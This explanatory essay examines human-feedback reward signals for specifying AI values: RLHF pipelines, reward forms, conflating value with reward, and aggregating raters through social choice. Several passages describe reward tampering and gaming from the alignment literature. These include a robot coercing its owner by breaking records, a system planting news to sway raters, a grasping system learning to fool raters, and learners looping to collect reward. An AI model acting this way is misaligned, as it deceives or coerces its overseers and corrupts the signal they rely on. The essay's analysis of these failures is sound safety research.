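# Reward signals given by people as a way to specify values

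## What a manual reward signal is and what it is asked to do

A manual reward signal is a stream of judgments that people give an AI system by hand, such as a score, a thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers. Training then adjusts the system so that people judge its behavior more favorably. People have taught programs to play video games this way, and developers use a later version of the method to train chatbots to follow instructions. A more ambitious proposal is to use such a signal to specify the values of humanity as a whole to a highly capable system.

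The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the system is in some situation, the state, and takes an action. The world moves to a new state and the system receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Rewards can be rare (a chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move in between), so training usually aims not at the next reward but at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

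return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. Since chance affects what follows from an action, the goal is the policy with the highest average return. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, states the goal this way.

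The reward can come from a reward function, a program written in advance that assigns a reward to every situation or action, such as the score counter of an Atari game. It can also come from a person who watches the system and presses a button. Or it can come from a reward model, a program that has learned from people's judgments to predict the reward they would give, and that can give rewards faster than a person could. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, analyse these as separate setups because each goes wrong in its own way. Strictly speaking, only the person with the button gives a manual signal. But a reward model predicts that signal, so any fault in the judgments it learned from carries over. Everitt and Hutter treat the button as a special case of the reward model, in which the model passes on the person's reward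 unchanged.

Liu and colleagues describe the standard way to train a language model on human feedback, which starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are good answers written by people. Raters, whose judgments make up the reward signal, then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, so that a larger gap between two scores means raters are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers with high scores. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the fine-tuned version, because it might then exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

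In this setup, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Many methods treat each prompt as independent, so the return is just the reward for one answer. The rater therefore judges a piece of text, and the return doesn't account for what happens after someone acts on it. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but it is a weak basis for anything one would want to call humanity's values.

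### The problem the signal is meant to solve

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, define value specification as the problem of getting an artificial general intelligence to work towards the right goals. An artificial general intelligence is a system that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Everitt and colleagues agree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so even a very clever system could have a silly objective and would pursue it cleverly. Bostrom also argues that specifying values is much harder than it looks. This claim has drawn criticism and replies, but specifying values would be difficult even if the strongest version of it were wrong.

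Everitt and Hutter borrow a case from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which one happy, conscious experience repeats everywhere until the heat death of the universe. This future would fully satisfy an instruction to maximise happiness, but most people find it repulsive because it lacks variety and growth. Anyone who adds those two to the instruction will have left out something else. By Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal well also tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. A slightly incomplete list of what people want can therefore be harmless as a description but dangerous as a target.

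Even for small tasks, it can be hard to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward function would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows what formula to write. A simple formula that roughly captures the idea will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

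Manual reward is attractive because people can often recognise what they want even when they cannot write it down. A cook who cannot define a well scrambled egg can still tell a good one from a bad one. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how one would write a reward function by hand. The obvious alternative, demonstrating the backflip, was also impractical because a person cannot easily steer a body with many joints and a very inhuman shape.

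Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this observation into a research programme and stated its two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, as machine learning has done with other fuzzy concepts, such as what makes a picture a picture of a cat. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. As an exception, they note that checking a bare yes or no to a hard question can be as difficult as answering it, though they expect evaluation to become easier again once the system must also explain its answer.

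Both assumptions concern one user and one system. Leike and colleagues set aside whose preferences a system should follow and how to trade off different people's preferences, and claim that their method works with any answer to those questions if people supply enough feedback. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but much of the present problem would remain even if they succeeded on their terms, because people rarely agree on questions of value as readily as almost any two viewers agree about a backflip after watching a clip of one or two seconds.

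A reward signal that specified humanity's values would have to represent very many people, including people who contradict one another and people unlike any of the raters. It would have to be right about the rare decisions with grave consequences, which raters have seen least often. Being right on average would not ensure this, because the average also counts judgments where a mistake is harmless, such as which of two jokes is funnier. The signal would also have to account for effects that may take years to appear, after the raters have given their judgment.

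The signal would also have to stay accurate while a capable system optimises it. Unlike the other demands, this one gets harder to meet as the technology improves. A weak learner tries only behaviour close to what raters have already seen, where the signal may be quite accurate. A strong learner searches widely, and if reward is high in some situations where the signal doesn't match people's values, training pushes the learner towards those situations. Meeting the other demands does not compensate for failing this one, because even a perfect average of everyone's judgments is of little use if the system can set the reward itself.

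### From pleasure and pain to preference data

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the mathematician Alan Turing described machines without any initial organisation and compared them with the cortex of an infant. He proposed that a teacher educate such a machine with signals for pleasure and pain. In one case Turing carried the education through, knowing exactly what the machine should become, until its organisation resembled that of the ACE, a computer he had designed.

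The opposite extreme is a learner of unlimited ability. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed a mathematical theory of such an agent, which he called AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains that AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future reward. No real computer can run it, and Hutter describes it as a definition more than an algorithm. He also asked what would happen if AIXI were put into a humanoid robot that got part of its reward from teachers. He thought it would listen to them, and that even crude teachers would be good enough as long as the reward tended in the right direction. He listed questions to settle before anyone tries the experiment, including whether the robot would manipulate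 or threaten the teacher to get more reward and whether it would hack the reward system. He guessed that it probably would not hack the system, because doing so would be like taking drugs, and a drugged agent dies early and misses later reward.

By 2008, researchers had trained robot dogs with the equivalent of a dog trainer's clicker, and an agent named Cobot had learned from the rewards of several users in an online text world. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reviews this work and adds a general method, "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The trainer watches the system play and sends positive or negative signals. The system learns to predict the trainer's reward and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. By its third game of Tetris, it was clearing about 66 lines, compared with 5 for the fastest of the self-taught programs in the paper's comparison.

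Programs that taught themselves from the game's own score over thousands of games ended up clearing hundreds of thousands of lines, while the best figure for the manually trained program is 66. A person's judgment did get that program to decent play quickly, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the human signal and how much from the very simple learner and its three games of practice.

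Knox and Stone designed TAMER to choose moves for their immediate reward and ignore the return, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the long-term effects of each move into account. Hutter's AIXI, by contrast, does its own planning, which will take in anything that raises future reward, including the teacher's behaviour. Knox and Stone also noticed that trainers raise their standards as the system improves, so the reward function keeps changing even when one person teaches one game.

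Manual reward then became hard to scale, because modern learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score in full. Christiano and colleagues got round this in 2017 by using a neural network as the reward model. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared pairs of short clips, taking three to five seconds per comparison. Between half an hour and five hours of this work per task was enough for the system to learn most of the tasks, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. Collecting judgments throughout training, as the policy changed, also kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The pipeline that now trains language models grew out of this design.

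There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much of training still relies on human judgment rather than AI raters or automatic checks. Liu and colleagues treat human comparisons as the core of the method, and list feedback from AI raters and "verifiable rewards" as extensions that need fewer of them. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise presents rewards from preferences alongside objectives based on verifiers. The number of human labels would be a poor measure of how much training depends on people, since in 2017 people judged under 1% of what the system did and were still the only source of its goal. AI raters and automatic checks are useful mainly where somebody has already settled what a good answer is, in a test or in written instructions. When people disagree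 about what is good, someone still has to choose a standard before a machine can apply it at scale.

### The remote control and what an action can reach

To see what can go wrong it helps to strip the arrangement down. Everitt and Hutter picture a person with a remote control that has two buttons, thumbs up for a reward of 1 and thumbs down for a reward of 0. They call this the human reward setup and draw it as a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. The main line runs like this:

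action → state of the world → what the rater observes → the rater → the reward signal

The rater's judgment also depends on their own values. The designer intends the system to influence this process only by changing the world for the better, after which the rater sees the improvement and presses thumbs up.

But the rater, the rater's eyes and the remote control are part of the world in which the system acts. Everitt and Hutter therefore add three arrows to their diagram for unintended direct effects of the action on the reward signal, the rater's observations and the rater. Their example for the signal is a robot that has its reward button on its head and finds that it can press the button by banging its head against a wall. For the observations, it is a system that plants stories in the rater's news feed about how much good it has done. For the rater, they imagine a household robot whose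 remote control works only with its owner's fingerprint and sends the reward over an encrypted link. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward falls below the maximum, without tampering with the remote control or the link.

A manual reward signal has advantages over a reward function written in advance. There is no formula to get wrong, and the system gains nothing by fooling its own sensors, because the person judges from their own observations. Everitt and Hutter nonetheless conclude that human reward offers more problems than solutions. The system has no direct access to the rater's observations or decision rule, and very different accounts of what the rater values can fit the same record of button presses. Everitt and Hutter also prove that for a system that only maximises the reward signal, a history of maximum rewards is optimal no matter what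 corruption produced it.

Everitt and Hutter analyse idealised agents that maximise expected reward, and they warn against reading too much into such results for practical systems. A trained policy may never find the unintended arrows in the diagram, or may find them and have no tendency to use them. The diagram is best read as showing what the designer has left open. The examples above are all hypothetical, and judging how likely any of them is for a given system requires a different kind of evidence.

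The true reward is what the people concerned would want given as reward, and the observed reward is what actually reaches the system. Distinguishing them helps separate two faults that are easily confused. A feedback error is a difference between the two rewards that the system did not cause. For example, a tired rater may press the wrong button, or a whole group of raters may prefer confident answers to correct ones. The first error is random and averages out over many raters, but the second is systematic and remains when more raters of the same kind are added. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random errors by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better of two clips might be.

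Tampering is a difference between true and observed reward that the system causes by acting on the rater, on what the rater sees, or on the channel. The channel is everything between the rater's judgment and the number, including buttons, software, storage and networks. Assuming a fixed rate of random answers doesn't help, because the system causes differences wherever they raise the reward. Extra raters don't help either if the system can rewrite the database that holds their answers. Corruption is a wider term for any difference between true and observed reward that depends on the state of the world, whatever the cause. It includes tampering and also some errors that only the rater is responsible for.

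The line between error and tampering is not always clear. In the one real case among Everitt and Hutter's examples for this setup, a system that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it appeared to a non-expert to be holding the object, and it collected the reward. At first this was an ordinary feedback error, since the rater misjudged what was on the screen. But raters made this mistake reliably, so training rewarded the behaviour that caused it, and from then on the system was producing the error, without needing any plan to deceive anyone.

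## Choosing what to ask people for: scores, approval or comparisons

A designer has to decide what a thumbs up should mean before asking people to give one. It could mean that things are going well now, that the system has just done the right thing, or that this attempt was better than another. If the learning algorithm treats one of these meanings as another, the system can learn seriously wrong behavior even if every rater is careful, honest and well informed.

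### Four forms a judgment can take

A score is a number that rates the present state. The theory of reinforcement learning requires scores because the return is a sum of such numbers. The rater has to judge the state itself, without giving it credit for what it may lead to, which is hard. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, that a chess player who only wants to win values the queen merely as a means, so losing it should leave the score at 0. Few chess teachers could give that score after watching a pupil throw away a queen. Scores also need a consistent scale, because adding them up means little if a seven on Friday is worth less than a seven on Monday, and different raters may use the scale differently. The advantage of scores is that they give the learner a lot of information, because they show how much better one state is than another, even when the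 two have nothing in common.

Approval is a judgment of an action that includes its expected consequences. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, define it by a single condition. Write δ(s, a) for the approval a person gives to action a in state s. Then

δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂) whenever the person prefers a₁ to a₂ in state s.

A policy is approval-optimal if it takes an action with the highest approval in every state. Only the order of the ratings matters, so ratings of 10 and 9 lead to the same optimal policy as ratings of 10 and −50. The sizes of the ratings become useful when a learner can't get everything right. A rater can give nearly equal approval to actions where the choice hardly matters, which directs the learner's effort elsewhere. Since the rater has already considered what comes later, the learner should ignore later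 rewards by setting the discount factor to 0.

Approval requires the rater to do the planning. Uesato and colleagues assume that the rater knows the environment well enough for the most approved action at each step to be the one that leads to the highest return. When an action's effects lie far off, the rater therefore has to predict them. Approval is also hard to give when actions are very small, since a person may know where a robot's arm should go without having any view on the current in its motors. However, approval need not take much of the rater's time. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier systems that learned Atari Bowling and simple 3D Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. In their own experiments, a program computed the approval from the true rewards, so they didn't test how well people can give it.

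In a comparison, the rater chooses the better of two results. The rater doesn't need a scale or any knowledge of how to do the task. As Liu and colleagues note, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. But each choice conveys very little information. It doesn't show whether the better answer was slightly or far better, or whether both were terrible, so a program has to reconstruct the reward from many choices.

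In a correction, the rater tells the system what it should have done instead, for example to turn the wheel further to the left. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes a correction method called COACH that uses no reward. Each piece of feedback changes the policy directly, while a second model learns to predict the feedback and sets the size of the change. Because the method doesn't add up feedback over time, it avoids the errors that summing can introduce. But the rater must know the better action, not just recognise good behaviour, which gives up much of the appeal of manual reward. A correction also doesn't show how much the mistake mattered. Uesato and colleagues make a similar complaint about training a system to imitate demonstrations, where the usual objective doesn't distinguish important actions from unimportant ones.

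### A learner that walks in circles

Scores look like the natural choice, because people hand out numbers, praise and treats readily. The difficulty is what they mean by them.

Suppose a trainer wants a learner to walk to a goal three steps away. The trainer gives +1 for each step toward the goal, 0 for a step back, and +5 more on arrival, which ends the task. A child would understand this at once. For a learner that maximises the return with a discount factor of 0.95, the two obvious plans compare as follows:

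straight to the goal: 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 × 6 ≈ 7.4

one step forward and one back, forever: 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10.3

So the learner circles. It can get a slightly higher return, about 10.7, by walking to the last square before the goal and then stepping back and forth without entering the goal.

The trainer can fix this in several ways. Lowering the discount factor below about 0.92 makes going straight to the goal the best choice, but it also makes the learner neglect anything that really is far off. Adding a reward on arrival works too, but the extra reward would have to exceed about 8.7 here, or about 49 if the discount factor were 0.99. The easiest fix is to penalize going backwards. With a penalty of 1 for each step back, circling forever returns only about 0.5. All of these fixes require the trainer to treat the numbers as rewards the learner will try to accumulate,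 and to check whether it could do so in some unintended way.

People mostly don't intend the rewards they give as incentives. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* by checking people's feedback for positive reward cycles, which are loops a learner could repeat to keep collecting reward. Someone who intends rewards as incentives has to avoid these loops, but someone who intends them as signals for "right" and "wrong" can ignore them, because a pupil who understands the signals won't exploit the loops.

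In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 39 people taught virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without stepping into the garden. Each of 24 trials showed a different dog taking a single step, and the participant responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. Participants also judged which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would find worthwhile. By their own standards, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would find worth repeating. With each step scored from −1 to 1, a six-step circuit through the garden and back to the start received an average total of 1.2. Results were similar when the slider offered only physical treatment (36 of 40 people) or only words (35 of 40).

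People who saw isolated steps by 24 different dogs may have had no chance to notice a loop. In a later experiment, 180 people therefore trained dogs that learned from their feedback during training, over ten "game days". Some dogs maximised reward. Others considered many behaviours the trainer might have in mind and gave more weight to those that explained the feedback so far. People successfully taught the whole task to the dogs that inferred what they meant. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path, but their trainers could not get them to complete the task consistently, because the dogs collected the rewards along the way instead of going into the house. The trainers did not reduce those rewards. A simulated trainer that rewarded entering the house generously and punished walking backwards or into the garden eventually taught every type of dog, which shows that the task was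 feasible.

This is strong evidence against summing such numbers as they are. But people don't all send the same signals. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction. Some trainers also use a lack of feedback as a signal, which a program that records silence as 0 would miss. Partly for this reason, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed learning algorithms that take the trainer's strategy into account.

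Researchers noticed before these experiments that human rewards contain advice. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, list a 2006 study of human teachers by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal among several works in which feedback reflected how to reach a goal as well as the goal itself. Knox and Stone's TAMER avoids the circling problem because it never adds rewards up. Later researchers tried to make it plan ahead with the reward it had learned. According to MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, this requires a model of the environment and special treatment of the point where the task ends. The end is a problem because, as in the example above, if most rewards are positive, finishing means giving up all the later ones.

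### Praise for improvement

TAMER still relies on people giving an action the same feedback whoever performs it. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that they don't. They told participants that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at walking to a yellow tile without crossing green ones, and for two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, people whose dog had been bad gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from people whose dog had taken this route all along and −10.8 from people whose dog had been good.

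MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people give something close to the advantage of an action, which measures how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average return if the learner follows its current policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the average return if it first takes action a and then follows that policy. Advantage accounts for several things good trainers do. They give less praise as a skill becomes routine, because an action the learner always takes is no better than usual. They praise large improvements more than small ones. They also praise a mediocre action if the learner has been doing worse, but criticize it if the learner has learned to do better.

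Their algorithm therefore makes the action just taken more likely after a positive number and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the number's size, without using a reward function. Confusingly, this method is also called COACH, here short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. They also proved that if the feedback equals the advantage, the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback, and proposed a variant that they proved converges.

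It is less certain how well advantage describes real trainers. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of 0, yet this dog got the lowest average of the three, although the difference from the good dog was not statistically significant. Ho and colleagues also had people train a dog that improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did. After seven days of perfect performance, rewards for steps along the path had fallen but were still clearly above 0, whereas pure advantage would have made them 0. By then the six-step circuit earned a total indistinguishable from 0, so trainers may remove some loops slowly and without intending to.

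A program that treats praise for improvement as a fixed score can unlearn a skill. When the trainer stops praising an action because the program has mastered it, a program like TAMER lowers its estimate of the action's value and may stop doing it. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case of this in their work with the robot.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Comparisons avoid the question of what a trainer means by +1, because raters don't supply numbers. The numbers come from a statistical model instead. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Liu and colleagues write in this form for two answers A and B to the same prompt:

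P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the rater is as likely to choose A as B. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater chooses A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95% of the time. The reward r is unknown, so training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The size of a reward gap thus depends only on how consistently people choose, not on how important the choice is. If 73% of raters prefer one joke to another, the gap is 1. If every rater prefers a mildly rude answer to one that would get somebody killed, the fit keeps improving as the gap widens, and the same happens if every rater prefers correct spelling to a typo. This matters for a signal that has to weigh rare, grave decisions against common, trivial ones.

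The formula also fixes only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities. This is harmless for a chatbot that gives one answer, but it can change the best policy in a task with many steps. Suppose that the goal is three steps away and worth 5, all other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is 0.95. Going straight to the goal returns about 4.5, and wandering forever returns 0. Adding 1 to the reward of every step explains choices between clips of equal length just as well, but now going straight returns about 7.4 and wandering returns 20. Whoever uses the learned reward has to decide where zero lies without help from the comparisons.

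### Mistaking prospects for reward

When people compare clips of behaviour, the designer also has to choose how to value each clip. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method adds up the rewards within each clip and uses the difference between the two sums to predict which clip people will prefer. Van Roy gives a simple case where this fails. A robot in a grid is rewarded only for reaching a treasure in the corner. Two clips end before it gets there, but in one it moves toward the treasure and in the other away from it. Both sums are 0, so the method predicts that raters will have no preference, but people would presumably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

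They would be judging its prospects, or in technical terms the value of the state in which the clip ends, meaning the return it can still expect. Marklund and colleagues use a model of such raters in which the worth of a clip is

sum of rewards in the clip + value of its final state

and ask what happens if an algorithm assumes that only the sum counts. In the simplest case, where raters compare single steps from the same starting state, the answer is stark. Given unlimited data, the algorithm learns the value of each state and takes it for the reward. With longer clips it learns a mixture.

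This can do harm, even though it rewards the system for getting into good positions. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example. A waiting state has a reward of 0 and is hard to leave. From there the system can move to a halfway state, which has a reward of −1, and then to the goal, which has a large reward and sends the system back to the waiting state. The system can also choose to stay in the halfway state.

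Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in a hundred. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except in the halfway state, where it is 5 instead of −1 because raters liked seeing the system so close to the goal. Under the learned reward, a full round earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the halfway state earns 5 per step. The system therefore goes to the halfway state and stays there, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get.

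The misreading needed for this is small. Marklund and colleagues describe a learned reward as conflating reward and value to degree β if, apart from shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

and a β of about 0.06 is enough to produce the numbers above. They prove that for any fixed β above 0, however small, the best policy under the learned reward is the worst one under the true reward, provided that the goal is valuable enough and the waiting state hard enough to leave.

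The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. They say the problem should be likely elsewhere when a system cannot often visit the most rewarding states but can linger in promising, unrewarding ones. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions. The player has to cross a ladder to reach a key, and completing the level ends the game. A system trained in 2018 on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. The same conditions hold wherever success ends the work. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, with a reward learned from comparisons of expert sessions. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is good progress, so the therapist could collect reward for it every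 week for as long as the patient kept coming, which a cured patient would not do.

Conflation causes another problem besides loitering when a signal is meant to express values. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. An assistant that assumes the person enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream. A reward model that can't separate ends from means will preserve people's current beliefs about how to get what they want, including mistaken ones, as if those beliefs were part of what they want.

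### Summed reward or regret

Another account is that raters prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions come closer to the best available. Regret is the advantage discussed earlier with the sign reversed, measured against the best possible policy instead of the learner's current one.

The two accounts predict the same preference when both clips start in the same state, but they can predict different ones when the starting points differ. For example, one clip might show a robot that starts two steps from the treasure and backs away one step, while another shows a robot that starts ten steps away and moves one step closer. A rater who judges by prospects prefers the first robot because it is still much nearer, but a rater who judges by regret prefers the second because it made the right decision.

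If raters do judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes summed rewards will learn the optimal advantage and treat it as a reward. In principle this is far safer than learning the value. The best action in any state has an optimal advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so no loop can earn a positive total. With a reward of 5 for arrival and the earlier discount factor, stepping back from two squares away to three earns about −0.46 each time. Bradley Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the best policies remain the best under this reward. But according to Marklund and colleagues, Knox's team also found that learners did poorly in a set of tasks with a definite end when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage. One plausible reason is that perfect behaviour earns exactly 0, so a small error that makes a loop's total slightly positive can make the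 learner prefer looping to finishing.

### Matching the question to the learner

Which of these forms is best depends largely on what the learner does with the answers. Approval should reflect a judgment of long-run prospects. A learner that looks only one step ahead can use such judgments safely if the rater's foresight is good, but they are misleading when summed as rewards. Approval therefore suits decisions whose consequences an experienced person can foresee. Scores suit the rarer cases where people care about the present state itself, such as whether a patient is in pain now. Corrections are efficient when the rater knows the right action.

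Comparisons are the easiest judgments for raters to give, so they are the most practical way to learn what large numbers of people think about things they could neither do nor measure. But the designer then needs an accurate model of what a choice means. Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward and the value separately from the same choices, so that the system can pursue only the reward. Marklund and colleagues doubt that perfect separation is achievable, given how little conflation it takes to ruin the policy in the three-state example.

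Designers can't tell from the reward curve that they chose the wrong kind of feedback, because a learner that circles or loiters is earning more of the reward it was given. They can tell from its behaviour, such as stopping just short of finishing, repeating a step that people once praised, or losing a skill when the praise tapers off. Showing raters a whole episode, rather than only the pieces they judged before, helps to locate the fault. If they reject the episode but stand by their verdict on each step, the fault is in how the designer added up their judgments.

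## Combining the judgments of many people into one signal

To specify what humanity values, a designer has to combine many people's answers into one reward for each outcome. The designer must decide whom to ask and how much each person's answer should count, because raters can't settle those questions by reporting their own preferences. The designer may make these decisions without noticing, since training produces a reward model whether or not anyone has considered them.

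### Decisions no rater can make

Before combining people's judgments, developers have to choose whom to ask. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start with everyone the system will affect. Since it isn't possible to question everyone, they suggest drawing a representative sample, having people elect representatives, or letting people delegate their say to someone they trust. Developers have often hired raters through labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, where the raters are people who want that work at the pay offered.

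Designers also choose which answers to keep after collecting them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from preference data. This changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many inconsistent answers express no real preference. They may well be right, but dropping these raters also changes whose values the signal reflects.

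Even when all raters count equally, a country with twice as many raters as another gets twice the weight. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that standard training already sets these weights through who enters the labelling pool. A designer could also set them openly, for example by giving experienced raters more say, but this would give up the democratic norm that all ballots count the same.

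Some of those affected can't give feedback. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people dedicated to the role might speak for small children and animals. Future people are harder to represent because nobody can check a guess about what they would want, whereas someone who speaks for a child can watch the child and correct a wrong guess. The system's own decisions may also affect how many future people there will be. The designer must decide how many votes the proxies get, and if opinion splits 51 to 49, three extra proxies on the smaller side change the outcome. With one vote each, future people could outvote everyone alive, but with none, the living could shift any burden onto them.

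Different raters may use the same rating scale differently. Asking them to compare options instead doesn't solve this, because a decisive person doesn't necessarily care more than a hesitant one. A designer can rescale everyone's values so that each person's worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1, but then somebody with a mild preference counts as much as somebody whose life depends on the result.

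In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the members' values. The theorem is of limited help because it doesn't determine the weights. It doesn't determine the scales of the members' values either, since multiplying one person's values by ten has the same effect as multiplying their weight by ten.

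### What pooling does with disagreement

The standard method pools everyone's comparisons anonymously and fits a single reward to them. Two raters who disagree then look the same as one rater who can't decide. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this method has worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

Suppose 100 people compare two ways for a system to behave, A and B, and that someone could measure on a common scale how much each person values them:

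| | 51 people | 49 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

If everyone picks the option they value more, A wins by 51 to 49, although B is worth more than twice as much on average. Compared with B, A is worth 0.1 more to each member of the majority and 1 less to each member of the minority.

A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives A a lead of only 0.04, which accurately reflects the close vote. Reinforcement learning can magnify this lead. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, ideal training would multiply the probability of each answer by e^(t × reward), then rescale the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger t. A system that started out choosing A and B equally often would then choose A 51% of the time if t is 1, and 98% if t is 100.

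The 51-to-49 result holds only if raters make almost no errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose less reliably when they care less, so the majority would mistakenly pick B more often than the minority would mistakenly pick A. In this example, A wins the pooled vote only if the majority chooses it more than 98% of the time. Noise in people's answers therefore carries some information about how much they care.

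The verdict that B is better also depends on the common scale. If the designer rescales each person's two values to 0 and 1, A also has the higher average, 0.51 to 0.49. The objection that the comparisons gave the wrong answer therefore relies on numbers that comparisons don't provide.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but leaves poorer students without information they need to afford college.

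### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a single reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. In their version, an option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another option. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

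The model's scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda count because, at the best fit, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. They show that the result also holds when some options appear more often than others, as long as the Borda count weights opponents accordingly.

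Borda can be a sensible rule because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show, it ranks options by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. It can fail when an option matters enormously to a few people. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from people's comparisons of options, even with unlimited data. Borda favours options that most people find tolerable over options that some love and others hate. This is reassuring in a signal meant to reflect everyone's values, but it can make the results bland.

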